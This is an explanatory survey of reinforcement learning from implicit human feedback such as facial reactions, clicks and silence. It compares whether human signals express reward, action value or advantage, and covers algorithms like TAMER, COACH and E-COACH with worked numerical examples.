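# Learning reward or advantage functions from implicit human feedback

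## What implicit feedback is and which quantities a learner needs

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or a robot) acts, receives a numerical score called reward, and gradually shifts towards actions that earn more of it. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write down the reward, so one option is to learn it from people. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, asks people for deliberate judgments, such as a button press, a rating or a choice between two answers. This explicit feedback takes effort. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) argues that button presses, annotations and comparisons demand people's attention and interrupt the interaction, which makes them awkward when an agent acts quickly or in real time.

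Implicit feedback is any human signal that carries information about how well an agent is doing, but that the person did not give in order to teach the agent. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) mentions scowls at robot vacuum cleaners and eyebrows raised at cruise control. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies how robots can learn from people, gives the example of someone who sets aside an object that a robot has just handed over. The person has no use for it yet, so it was the wrong object to hand over at that moment. In a conversation with a language model, the signal may be a correction, the word "undo", or the user moving on to the next step, all of which *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) uses as cues.

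### Where authors draw the line

That definition is based on purpose, and not everybody uses it. The distinction between implicit and explicit feedback comes from information retrieval, the field behind search engines. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) explains that, in that field, people give implicit feedback when they judge relevance in the course of their own task, perhaps unaware that a system uses their judgment. They give explicit feedback knowingly, through an interface built for it.

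Clicks are the standard example of implicit feedback. In *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005) had students search with Google while an eye tracker recorded which results they looked at. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often but clicked far more on the first. Relevance also affected clicks. When the researchers secretly reversed the order of the results, the average rank of a clicked link went from 2.66 to 4.03, though each condition had only five or six usable eye recordings. They concluded that a click is a poor measure of a page's relevance on its own, but a reasonably accurate measure of its relevance compared with the other results shown.

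*Learning Something from Nothing*, by Loftin, Peng and colleagues, treats a trainer's silence as implicit feedback. Participants trained a virtual dog to chase rats, and could reward it, punish it or do nothing. In 125 of the 227 sessions in the first two studies, trainers usually rewarded correct moves and ignored wrong ones. In 6 sessions, they usually punished wrong moves and ignored correct ones. Silence suggests a mistake if it comes from the first kind of trainer, and approval if it comes from the second. For example, if a trainer never misjudges a move and stays silent after 10% of correct moves and 90% of wrong ones, and both kinds of move were equally likely beforehand, silence makes a mistake nine times as likely as a correct move. How often silence is informative depends on who is training. The early studies recruited partly among dog trainers. In a later study with paid online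 workers, trainers frequently gave both rewards and punishments in 151 of the 178 sessions with the dog, so a learner could infer little from their silence.

Writers on robotics tend to define implicit feedback by the channel it comes through. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* (2020) classifies feedback as implicit if it does not come directly through an interface, which includes laughter and spoken praise. Li (2024), in *A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems*, contrasts clear numerical input with natural interaction, so a gesture that commands a wheelchair is implicit even though the person intends it as an instruction.

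*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) treats intent and form of expression as separate dimensions of feedback. Someone who grimaces at a household robot's cleaning doesn't intend to teach it, while someone who tells it "I was not satisfied" does, but the paper classes both signals as implicit in form because a program has to interpret them. It writes the measured signal as $m$ and its translation into usable feedback as $\phi$. For a slider or a button, the translation can be trivial, $\phi(m)=m$, but for a grimace it has to be a statistical model, $\phi_\theta(m)$, with parameters $\theta$ fitted to data. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) instead classes natural language as explicit and reserves "implicit" for the side effects of actions with other purposes, such as hitting a robot's emergency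 stop.

These usages are inconsistent, so readers have to check which one each paper uses. Purpose seems the better criterion because it can change how a signal relates to what it is evidence of. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that people who mean to teach may behave differently from people who are just pursuing their own ends. A model of smiles fitted to people who were trying to teach a robot might fail on people who were only watching it. An implicit signal can also become explicit. Cui and colleagues warn that someone who knows that a system adapts to their reactions may fake a reaction to manipulate it. By this criterion, a user who types "no, undo that" to get a job done gives implicit feedback, while a trainer who withholds praise as a lesson gives explicit feedback, though of an unusual kind.

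### Reward, value and advantage

To learn from implicit feedback such as a smile, an agent needs to turn it into one of the quantities used in reinforcement learning. These quantities come from the Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential choice. The model has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, probabilities $T$ for the next state given the current state and action, a reward function $R$, a distribution $d_0$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of choosing action $a$ in state $s$.

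The reward $r_t$ scores the single step $t$. The agent's aim is a policy that makes the expected discounted sum of rewards, the return, as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

With $\gamma=0.9$, a reward one step away is multiplied by 0.9 and a reward two steps away by 0.81. A discount factor below 1 also keeps the discounted sum finite when the task never ends, as long as rewards stay bounded.

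Reward looks at one step only. The action value looks ahead. It is the return to expect if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

$$Q^\pi(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots \;\big|\; s_0=s,\ a_0=a,\ \text{later actions from } \pi\,\big]$$

The state value averages this over the actions that the policy might take, and the advantage is the difference between the two:

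$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,Q^\pi(s,a), \qquad A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$$

An action has a positive advantage in a state if its expected return is higher than the policy's average return from that state. Because advantages are measured relative to this average, they sum to zero in each state when weighted by the policy's action probabilities.

An optimal policy has the highest return of any policy, and a star marks its quantities $Q^*$, $V^*$ and $A^*$. The value $V^*(s)$ is the largest $Q^*(s,a)$ over all actions, so the optimal advantage $A^*$ is zero for a best action and negative for every other. An optimality label indicates only whether an action is a best one in its state, not how far it falls short.

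These quantities can differ widely. For example, suppose a state has two actions and $\gamma=0.9$. Action L gives a reward of 0 now and 6 on the next step, after which the task ends. Action R gives a reward of 1 and ends the task at once. The action value of L is $0+0.9\times 6=5.4$ and that of R is 1 under any policy, because no choices remain after either action.

| Quantity | L | R |
|---|---|---|
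| Reward | 0 | 1 |
| Action value | 5.4 | 1 |
| Optimality label | yes | no |
| Optimal advantage | 0 | −4.4 |
| Advantage, policy picks L half the time | 2.2 | −2.2 |
| Advantage, policy picks L nine times in ten | 0.44 | −3.96 |

Reward ranks R first, and all the other rows rank L first. For the policy that picks L half the time, the state value is $0.5\times5.4+0.5\times1=3.2$, so L has an advantage of $5.4-3.2=2.2$. If the policy picks L nine times in ten, the state value rises to 4.96 and the advantage of L falls to 0.44. If the policy picks L with probability $p$, the advantage of L is $4.4(1-p)$, which approaches zero as the agent learns to pick L, even though the action value of L stays at 5.4.

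Suppose a person watches the agent choose L and smiles. If smiles express reward, this one stands for 0. If they express action value, it stands for 5.4, and if they express advantage, it stands for 2.2 early in training and 0.44 later. Advantage is plausible because *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) describes a strategy in which trainers gradually praise a good action less as the agent adopts it, but which quantity people's reactions express is an empirical question. The correct reaction also depends on the discount factor. For an observer who discounts the future so heavily that $\gamma$ is below one sixth, R is the better action and a frown at L would be correct.

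### The hidden reward and the two-stage scheme

Cui and colleagues gave the general problem a formal statement, under the name learning from implicit human feedback. They keep the states, actions, transition probabilities, starting distribution and discount factor of the Markov decision process and change the rest:

$$\langle S, A, T, R^{\mathcal H}, X^{\mathcal H}, \Xi, d_0, \gamma\rangle$$

Here $R^{\mathcal H}$ is the reward function that the human $\mathcal H$ has in mind, which the agent never observes. $X^{\mathcal H}$ is the set of possible observations of the person, such as a second of video of their face. The observation function $\Xi$ gives the probability of each observation $x$, conditional on the states and actions so far and the hidden reward function: $\Xi(x \mid s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\ldots;R^{\mathcal H})$. The observations need not be synchronised with the agent's actions. The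 agent must still maximise the return under $R^{\mathcal H}$.

The set-up resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that cannot see its full situation, except that the hidden part is the reward function. Cui and colleagues assume that $R^{\mathcal H}$ stays fixed, but a person's reaction to the same action may change because it also depends on what they currently believe about the task and the agent's policy. States in this formulation include the task state and everything else in the person and the surroundings that influences a reaction.

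The agent does not know $R^{\mathcal H}$, and at first it does not know $\Xi$ either. If a person smiles when a simulated taxi picks up a passenger, they may want pickups and smile when things go well, or they may want the taxi to miss passengers and smile when things go badly. Both cases can produce the same recording, and more recordings of the same kind cannot distinguish them without a further assumption or outside information.

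Their EMPATHIC framework gets the outside information in two stages. In the first, researchers choose a training task whose reward they know and give observers a reason to want the agent to succeed (in their own experiment, pay that rose and fell with the agent's score). This brings the hidden reward close to the known one. The researchers record the observers' reactions and compute the target, the task quantity they hope to estimate from those reactions, at every time step. They then use the targets as labels to train a decoder, a function that maps reactions to the target. The decoder's input includes only the reactions, not the task state or action, so that researchers can use it on a different task. In the second stage, a person watches an agent attempt a task with little or no reward of its own, and the decoder estimates the target from the person's reactions. The agent can use these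 estimates to improve its policy directly, to decide what to explore, or to infer $R^{\mathcal H}$.

The choice of target determines the labels in the first stage. A recording of the smile after L is labeled 0, 5.4 or 2.2, depending on the target. Reward labels are the easiest to produce, since the task supplies them. Action values require a computation over what happens later. Advantages also require choosing whose policy sets the average, and the policy the observer expects the agent to follow may differ from the one it actually follows.

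Implicit feedback is attractive because it requires little effort from the user. Cui and colleagues describe reactions as placing no burden on the person, who produces them whether or not anything is learning. *Learning User Preferences via Reinforcement Learning with Spatial Interface Valuing* (2019) says instead that every form of feedback adds some mental load, and that explicit feedback adds the most. Part of the disagreement is about the definition, since that paper is concerned with subtle cues by which a person guides the agent, and guiding takes some thought. But "no burden" is a little generous under either definition. Somebody has to recruit and pay the observers in the first stage, and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out, the second stage needs a person present throughout training, because the decoder needs reactions as input.

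The other drawback of implicit feedback is that it is noisy and ambiguous. *Exploring Implicit Human Responses to Robot Mistakes* (2016) reports that people smiled and nodded after a robot's correct actions and frowned and averted their eyes after its errors, but they differed a good deal in expressiveness, and some people's reactions did not match the event. Cui and colleagues note that a smile can mean satisfaction, encouragement, amusement or frustration, and they expect implicit feedback to be less informative than explicit feedback over the same length of time. Some facial movements last less than half a second, and the person may be reacting to something else in the room.

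Reactions also lag behind events by varying amounts and sometimes come before them, so a learner must decide which event each reaction belongs to. This is the problem of credit assignment, and in the example above the answer depends on which quantity the learner is decoding. A smile just after the 6 arrives may be a prompt response to the payment or a late response to the choice of L. A decoder for rewards should attach the smile to the payment, but a decoder for action values might have to attach it to the choice.

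## Theory: which quantity does a human reaction express?

Most research on this question has used deliberate feedback, because a key press is easier to record and interpret than a smile. A person watches an agent and presses one key for good behaviour and another for bad, and researchers model what the presses mean. The models differ mainly in whether the person already takes the future into account when choosing a key, and whether that choice depends on how the agent usually behaves.

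### TAMER: a judgment that already looks ahead

Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, argued that trainers already consider an action's long-term consequences when they give feedback. Someone teaching a program to play Tetris can see that a badly placed piece will cause trouble ten moves later and press the "bad" key at once. The press then directly labels a recent action, so the agent has no reason to add up future presses.

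Their framework is called TAMER, for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. It turns the problem into ordinary prediction. Let $H(s,a)$ be the feedback that the trainer would give to action $a$ in state $s$. The agent fits an estimate $\hat H$ to the feedback it receives and picks the action with the highest prediction:

$$a=\arg\max_{a}\hat H(s,a)$$

This amounts to a discount factor of zero. The estimate only has to rank the actions in each state correctly, so its values can differ from those of $H$. In the earlier example, action L gives a reward of 0 now and 6 one step later, while action R gives 1 immediately. A trainer who fits TAMER's assumptions would praise L.

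The best argument for TAMER is how fast people can teach with it. Nine people trained Tetris agents, and by the third game the agents cleared 65.89 lines per game on average. An earlier program that learned without a trainer, and also improved within a few games, cleared 5 lines at that stage and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Others eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they needed thousands of games and showed no learning in the first hundred. In Mountain Car, where a car must rock between two hills to build momentum, agents taught by 19 trainers earned more reward over twenty episodes than two tuned versions of a standard learning algorithm.

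These results show that the TAMER reading works, but they don't rule out others. An agent that only compares actions can learn from any signal that ranks the better action higher, and action value and advantage give the same ranking within a state. Knox and Stone suspected that $H$ changes over time, because trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. They hadn't tested this, but they chose learning methods that could follow a changing target.

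### Policy shaping: a label with errors

Policy shaping, which Griffith and colleagues introduced in 2013, ignores the size of the feedback. Each "good" or "bad" is a vote on whether the action is optimal, and the vote is right with probability $C$. Suppose that errors are independent and that the action is as likely as not to be optimal beforehand. If $\Delta$ is the number of good votes minus the number of bad ones, Bayes' rule gives

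$$P(\text{optimal})=\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta}+(1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

With $C=0.8$, three good votes and one bad one give $\Delta=2$ and a probability of 94%. With $C=0.5$, the trainer is guessing, and the probability stays at 50% however many votes there are. This model is attractive because an occasional mistaken vote does little harm, and nobody has to decide whether two presses mean "twice as good".

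Its weak point is that it assumes errors are independent. If a trainer praises a mediocre action because the agent used to do something worse, all the votes are wrong in the same direction, and collecting more of them makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

Loftin and colleagues extended this approach to silence. Their model adds the probability $\mu^+$ that the trainer does nothing after a correct action and the probability $\mu^-$ that the trainer does nothing after a wrong one. The learner can estimate both from the trainer's feedback. A silence multiplies the odds that the action was correct by $\mu^+/\mu^-$, so it has no effect if the two probabilities are equal. The trainer in the earlier example was nine times as likely to stay silent after a mistake as after a correct move, so two silences after the same action divide the odds by 81.

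A TAMER agent never learns from silence, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or may be satisfied and have stopped training. There is some support for this caution. Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent could not get any better. Silence is informative only while the trainer's feedback habits stay the same, so a learner that expected these trainers to praise good moves would have mistaken their satisfaction for criticism.

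### COACH: feedback relative to the current policy

TAMER, policy shaping and the model of silence all treat feedback as independent of what the agent currently does. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* tested this assumption with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a goal as fast as possible without crossing green cells. The researchers told them that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog took a longer route around them, and a good dog took the shortest route around them. After every step, participants rated the dog on a slider from −50 to 50, with labels such as scolding and treats.

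The researchers scripted all of the dog's moves. For two episodes it behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third, it always took the detour, so every group judged the same first step.

| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean feedback | Median feedback | Advantage of the step under that behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | zero |
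| Good | −10.8 | −18 | negative |

The only significant differences were between the bad group and each of the others. The paper doesn't report the number of participants, but the change of sign is good evidence that people don't judge an action only on its own merits.

The middle row fits the advantage model poorly, though. A dog that takes its usual detour is following its policy, so the step has an advantage of zero, yet participants punished it. Perhaps they expected improvement after two rounds of feedback, or compared the detour with the best route. Optimal advantage, which is negative for the detour whatever the dog did before, fits the alright and good groups but not the bad one. So the experiment shows that feedback depends on the policy, but not that it equals the advantage.

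The paper's other argument for advantage is that it reproduces three strategies that animal trainers use. The first is diminishing returns, the fading praise mentioned earlier, which matches how the advantage of L shrinks as the agent learns to pick it. The second is differential feedback, in which large improvements earn more praise than small ones, as the definition of advantage implies. The third is called policy shaping, but is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' algorithm of the same name. The trainer praises a mediocre action while it is better than what the agent usually does, and punishes it once it is worse. For example, if three actions have values of 0, 5 and 10, the middle action has an advantage of about 5 when the agent nearly always picks the worst action, and about −5 when it nearly always picks the best.

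COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) is the learning algorithm that the paper builds on this idea. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates from rewards how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. COACH drops the critic and puts the person's feedback $f$ in its place:

$$\Delta\theta_t=\alpha_t\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\frac{f_{t+1}}{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

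Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The gradient $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ is the direction in which the action becomes more likely, so praise raises the action's probability and criticism lowers it. Dividing by that probability keeps frequent actions from gaining merely because they receive more updates.

If $f$ equals the advantage, the average update follows the gradient of the expected return, and the policy converges to a local optimum. The same holds if $f$ equals the action value, or the advantage plus any amount $v(s)$ that depends only on the state. The extra amount cancels on average because the action probabilities always sum to 1:

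$$\sum_a \nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,v(s)=v(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

If the policy in the example with L and R picks each action half the time and its only parameter is the log-odds of L, the factor $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$ is 0.5 after L and −0.5 after R.

| What the feedback expresses | After L | After R | Average push towards L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage | 2.2 | −2.2 | 1.1 |
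| Action value | 5.4 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Optimality label | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Reward | 0 | 1 | −0.25 |

Advantage and action value have the same average effect, so COACH's success in learning from someone doesn't show which of the two their feedback expresses. Fading praise would be better evidence for advantage, since the action value of L stays at 5.4 throughout. But trainers may also praise less because they are tired, which is why the paper needed the dog experiment. One-step reward pushes the policy the wrong way unless the algorithm also credits L with the later payment of 6. COACH can do this with an eligibility trace, a fading record of past actions that lets new feedback also change how likely those actions are in future.

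The researchers also compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. COACH learned all five behaviours they tried, each in under two minutes, while TAMER learned three. TAMER also tended to forget. In one case, a burst of rewards had taught the robot to stay still near a ball, and other rewards had taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. With both objects in view, it correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing so, it drove forward. If the burst had raised the prediction for staying to 5, and the prediction for driving forward was 3, TAMER would treat a single reward of 1 as evidence that staying is worth only 1 and lower its prediction, perhaps below 3. In COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

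That is a weakness of TAMER if praise fades. The comparison as a whole is less convincing, because the only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately gave the fading and graded praise that COACH is designed to exploit.

### What E-COACH proves

People may not all give feedback in the same way, so an algorithm that copes with several kinds would be useful. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, proposed a variant called E-COACH, for episodic COACH, and analysed it under feedback that equals the reward, the advantage or a label for whether the action matches the trainer's intended policy. At each step $t$ of an episode, it makes two updates:

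$$e_{t+1}=e_t+\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t),\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\alpha\,\gamma^t f_{t+1}\,e_{t+1}$$

The term $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ equals the ratio $\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta/\pi_\theta$ from COACH. The trace $e$ records all the episode's actions, so each piece of feedback adjusts the probability of every action so far. The factor $\gamma^t$ discounts feedback that arrives late in the episode.

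If the feedback is the one-step reward, each action is credited with the discounted sum of the rewards that followed it. Averaged over episodes, the resulting update is the gradient of the return, which the standard algorithm REINFORCE also estimates. If the feedback is the advantage, the trace also credits an action with the advantages of later actions, but these average to zero under the current policy, so only the action's own advantage remains on average. For policy feedback, which is 1 when the action matches the target policy and 0 otherwise, the argument is that only the target policy receives a 1 at every step, so an agent that maximises the sum must copy it.

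The proofs assume that the trainer always follows the chosen formula exactly, so they don't cover a trainer who mixes formulas or makes mistakes. They also guarantee convergence only to a local optimum or a saddle point, which may not be a good policy. For policy feedback, Shah and colleagues show that the learned policy loses at most $W\delta$ in value, where $W$ is the largest absolute return from the starting state and $\delta$ is the distance between the learned policy and an optimal one. But they assume that E-COACH gets within $\delta$ of an optimal policy, which convergence to a local optimum doesn't guarantee.

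The argument for policy feedback also depends on the 1s continuing for ever, but people stop reacting when a task is over. Suppose that $\gamma=0.9$ and the agent is one step from the goal. Finishing earns a single 1. Stepping away earns 0 and stepping back earns 1, so repeating this for ever earns $0.9+0.9^3+0.9^5+\cdots\approx4.7$. A learner that sums the labels would therefore stay near the goal without reaching it. This failure doesn't always occur. In a simulation on a 10-by-10 grid, Shah and colleagues found that E-COACH did well with all three kinds of feedback. TAMER did badly with reward feedback, as expected, because it doesn't look ahead, and had some difficulty with advantage feedback.

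They criticize the original COACH for leaving out $\gamma^t$ and so behaving as if the future were not discounted. In their example, going left is worth about 14 when $\gamma$ is close to 1 and about 4 when it is close to 0, while going right is worth about 10 either way. Right is the better choice below $\gamma=0.6$, but COACH under reward feedback would still go left. They accept the original convergence argument for advantage feedback.

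### Positive circuits: feedback mistaken for reward

Hovering near the goal is one case of a more general problem, which is that positive feedback can make looping worth more than finishing the task. Suppose an approving watcher gives 0.5 for each step of a four-step loop and 1 for finishing. Each lap earns 2, while finishing earns 1 and ends the feedback. A learner that treats this feedback as reward and doesn't discount it will circle forever. Discounting helps only if it is severe, because endless circling is worth $0.5/(1-\gamma)$, which is more than 1 for any discount factor above 0.5 and is 50 at $\gamma=0.99$. A TAMER agent finishes because it compares only the immediate feedback, which is 1 for finishing and 0.5 for another step of the loop.

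*Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone) named this the positive circuits problem and attributed it to people's bias towards positive feedback. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) documented the bias. It reports that 16 of 18 trainers in an experiment by Thomaz and Breazeal gave more positive than negative feedback in the first quarter of training, when the agent was usually at its worst. In two of Knox and Stone's own data sets, one from Tetris and one from Mountain Car, 45 of 46 trainers gave more positive than negative feedback in total, and the other gave equal amounts. The eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear even ten lines a game also gave mostly positive feedback.

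This bias is also a problem for the view that feedback equals the advantage. Advantages average zero under the agent's policy, so praise and criticism should roughly balance, and optimal advantages are never positive. Trainers seem to add encouragement on top of whatever they are judging. COACH without a trace can tolerate encouragement that is the same for every action in a state, because it cancels on average, but an algorithm that sums feedback over time can't.

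To see how much this hurts performance, Knox and Stone used models of 19 trainers' feedback from the earlier Mountain Car study as reward functions, with different discount factors. With no discounting, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at $\gamma=0.99$, 18 did. The agents earned more predicted human reward when they failed than when they succeeded. But the trainers had taught agents that ignored future reward, and they might have given different feedback to agents that considered it.

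A second experiment removed that objection. Online workers trained an agent live in a 30-cell maze, with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose, and the difference between 0 and 1 was significant ($p=0.0006$), although each group had only seven to ten people. Of all the trainers, 86.6% created at least one positive circuit. Trainers tried to adapt to the higher discount factors, but not enough to prevent the drop in success. Most at 0.99 and 1 gave more negative than positive feedback, unlike those at 0, and one at 0.9 remarked that only the punishment key seemed to work.

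Knox and Stone then changed the task so that the agent returned to the start immediately after reaching the goal and kept receiving reward. In the example above, suppose the route to the goal also takes four steps and earns 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each trip now earns 2.5, compared with 2 for a lap of the loop, so the agent heads for the goal. In the experiment, performance was generally high for every discount factor below 1. They also found evidence that an agent that looks ahead can learn where the goal is as well as which steps to take, which helps when a familiar path is blocked. However, the change worked less well when the agent mainly updated its estimates for states near its current position, as many practical algorithms do.

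### Optimal advantage mistaken for reward

Treating an advantage as a reward is sometimes harmless. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, studied this for comparisons, in which a person sees two short stretches of behaviour and says which is better. The usual model assumes that people prefer the stretch with more reward, and the alternative assumes that they prefer the one with less regret. Regret is the expected return lost through suboptimal actions, which is the negative of the sum of the optimal advantages. Suppose every step gives a reward of −1, and one agent walks two steps towards the goal while another walks two steps away. Both earn −2, so the reward model predicts no preference. The first has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, so the regret model predicts that people prefer the first.

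Both models have the same mathematical form. If $g$ is either the reward or the optimal advantage of a step, the probability of preferring stretch $\sigma_1$ to $\sigma_2$ is

$$P(\sigma_1\succ\sigma_2)=\mathrm{logistic}\Big(\sum_{t} g(\sigma_{1,t})-\sum_{t} g(\sigma_{2,t})\Big)$$

A program fits $g$ to people's choices in the same way under either assumption. So if people judge by regret, a program meant to learn a reward function instead learns an approximation of the optimal advantage.

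Mistaking the exact optimal advantage for a reward does not change which policies are optimal. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so for any discount factor, the highest possible total from any state is 0, and an agent reaches it only by choosing a best action every time. There are no positive circuits either, because no action scores above 0. Learning is even faster with this reward, since each step immediately shows whether the action was optimal. But the learning is unnecessary, because the agent could just pick the highest-scoring action.

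The danger comes from errors in the estimate. Adding a constant to every step's score doesn't change any comparison between stretches of equal length, so the data can't determine that constant. If it comes out so high that some loop has a positive total, an agent that maximises the undiscounted sum will never finish. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will finish as soon as it can, even when it should carry on. Knox and colleagues compared maximising the sum of the learned scores with picking the highest-scoring action in 1,080 runs on small grid tasks. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of those the direction of the difference matched this explanation. In the other two, both methods were close to optimal. When the comparisons included steps after the end of the task, all worth zero, the highest score in each state moved closer to 0 but didn't reach it.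 The preferences in these tests were generated from the regret model, so the tests only show what happens if people judge by regret. As evidence that people do, Knox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the regret model fitted human choices better.

The advantage in COACH is relative to the current policy and can be positive, so this argument doesn't apply to it. A different argument applies if the person keeps judging against the same policy $\pi$. The advantage $A^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected value of $r+\gamma V^\pi(s')-V^\pi(s)$, where $s'$ is the next state. When an agent adds up these terms along its path with the same discount factor, the state values cancel, leaving the expected return minus $V^\pi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Since the agent's actions don't change $V^\pi(s_0)$, maximizing the sum also maximizes the expected return. But if the person's baseline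 moves with the agent, the reward changes during learning. Shah and colleagues leave open whether Q-learning, a standard algorithm that sums future reward, converges in that case, though it did well in their simulation.

Knox and colleagues apply their argument to language models such as ChatGPT. Developers fit a function to people's choices between responses, then train the model to produce responses that score highly, without considering later turns of the conversation. Ignoring later turns needs a justification if the score is a reward, but it is correct if the score is an optimal advantage, which already accounts for them.

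### Do these models fit people who are not teaching?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who were trying to teach or had agreed to judge. In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone told the Tetris trainers they would train an agent through positive and negative reinforcement. Participants in the virtual dog experiment knew they were training the dog, and those in the maze experiment were told to give reward and punishment. It is mostly a matter of inference whether the models also describe reactions not meant to teach, such as a spontaneous scowl.

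TAMER's central assumption seems the least likely to carry over to implicit feedback. Trainers look ahead because they want to correct a mistake before it does harm. Someone who is only watching has no reason to evaluate each move, and may instead react when the consequences arrive. In the L and R example, the smile would then come with the payment of 6 and would express something closer to reward. An engaged spectator might still wince at a bad move, so what a reaction expresses probably depends on how well the person understands the task and how much they care about it.

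Implicit reactions are more likely to depend on the policy, because this doesn't require any intention to teach. Someone whose robot vacuum usually gets stuck under a chair may smile the first time it gets out, but not notice once it does so regularly. Brain recordings provide some indirect support. The P300, a peak in the brain's electrical activity about 300 milliseconds after a stimulus, tends to be larger for rarer stimuli, and what counts as rare depends on what the agent usually does. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) lists surprise among the processes associated with the P300. But a rare success and a rare blunder can both be surprising, so surprise alone doesn't show whether the advantage is positive or negative.

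For signals such as facial expressions and brain activity, Poole and Lee suggest that categories may be easier to obtain than numerical values. That favours something like the optimality label. A model such as policy shaping allows for errors in the labels but assumes that they are independent, and a decoder that mistakes one person's concentration for displeasure will do so repeatedly. Silence also has a different meaning for these signals, because a trainer chooses to withhold praise, whereas most people's faces are still when they watch something. A model like that of Loftin and colleagues could still estimate how often a person reacts to good and bad actions, though the two rates may differ only slightly.

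People who are not teaching may have less reason to encourage the agent, so the bias towards positive feedback could shrink or even reverse. Positive circuits would still be possible because the decoder can add its own bias. If it overestimates every step by 0.1, it adds a spurious 10 to the value of circling forever at $\gamma=0.99$. Underestimating every step would create an incentive to end the task early.

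A direct test could reuse the experiment with the dog. Researchers would ask people only to watch, vary the dog's behavior in the first two episodes between groups, and film people's faces during the first step of the third episode, which would be the same for every group. The expressions should differ between groups if reactions express the advantage, but not if they express one-step reward or optimality. Cui and colleagues took a different approach and tried to decode six further targets from observers' faces.

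## Theory: how a decoded quantity trains a policy

Suppose a decoder works and returns an estimate $y_t$ of its target after each step $t$. The agent still needs a rule for using these estimates to improve its behaviour. The learning process can use $y_t$ in several places, and a target that suits one place can do harm in another.

Some of these rules need an estimate before the agent acts, when there is no reaction to decode. For these, the agent fits a second model, $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts the decoder's output from the state and action. TAMER fits the same kind of model to key presses. Such a model also lets the agent keep learning after the person has left.

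### Inferring the reward and planning

The most indirect approach is to use the decoder to work out what the person wants. The agent starts with a list of candidate reward functions and a probability $b(R)$ for each. After each reaction, Bayes' rule favours the candidates that make the decoder's output likely:

$$b_{t+1}(R)\propto b_t(R)\,P(y_t\mid s_t,a_t,R)$$

For example, the person watching the simulated taxi may want it to pick up passengers or to miss them. Suppose the decoder reports approval after 70% of steps that serve the person's goal and 30% of steps that work against it. If both goals are equally likely at first, each report of approval after a pickup multiplies the odds that the person wants pickups by 7/3. After three such reports, the probability that the person wants pickups is 93%.

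The agent then plans, which means that it computes a policy from the transition probabilities instead of learning by trial and error. The expected return is linear in the reward, so if the agent learns nothing more about the person, the best policy is the one that is optimal for the average reward function:

$$\bar R(s,a)=\sum_R b(R)\,R(s,a)$$

This approach works with any target, because the agent can compute the reward, action value, advantage or optimality label that each candidate reward function implies and compare it with the decoder's output. For every target except reward, the agent has to solve the task once per candidate. It also needs to know the transition probabilities, and it can't discover a reward function that isn't among the candidates.

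### Changing the reward

A simpler option is to add the predicted output to the task's own reward, with a weight $\beta$:

$$R'(s,a)=R(s,a)+\beta\,\hat H(s,a)$$

If the task has no reward of its own, $\hat H$ replaces $R$. In the maze experiment described earlier, Knox and Stone used a model of the trainer's key presses as $\hat H$. Their agent planned with value iteration, which repeatedly recomputes each state's value from the values of the states it can lead to. The agent updated the values of all states in the maze every 20 milliseconds, or about 40 times per step.

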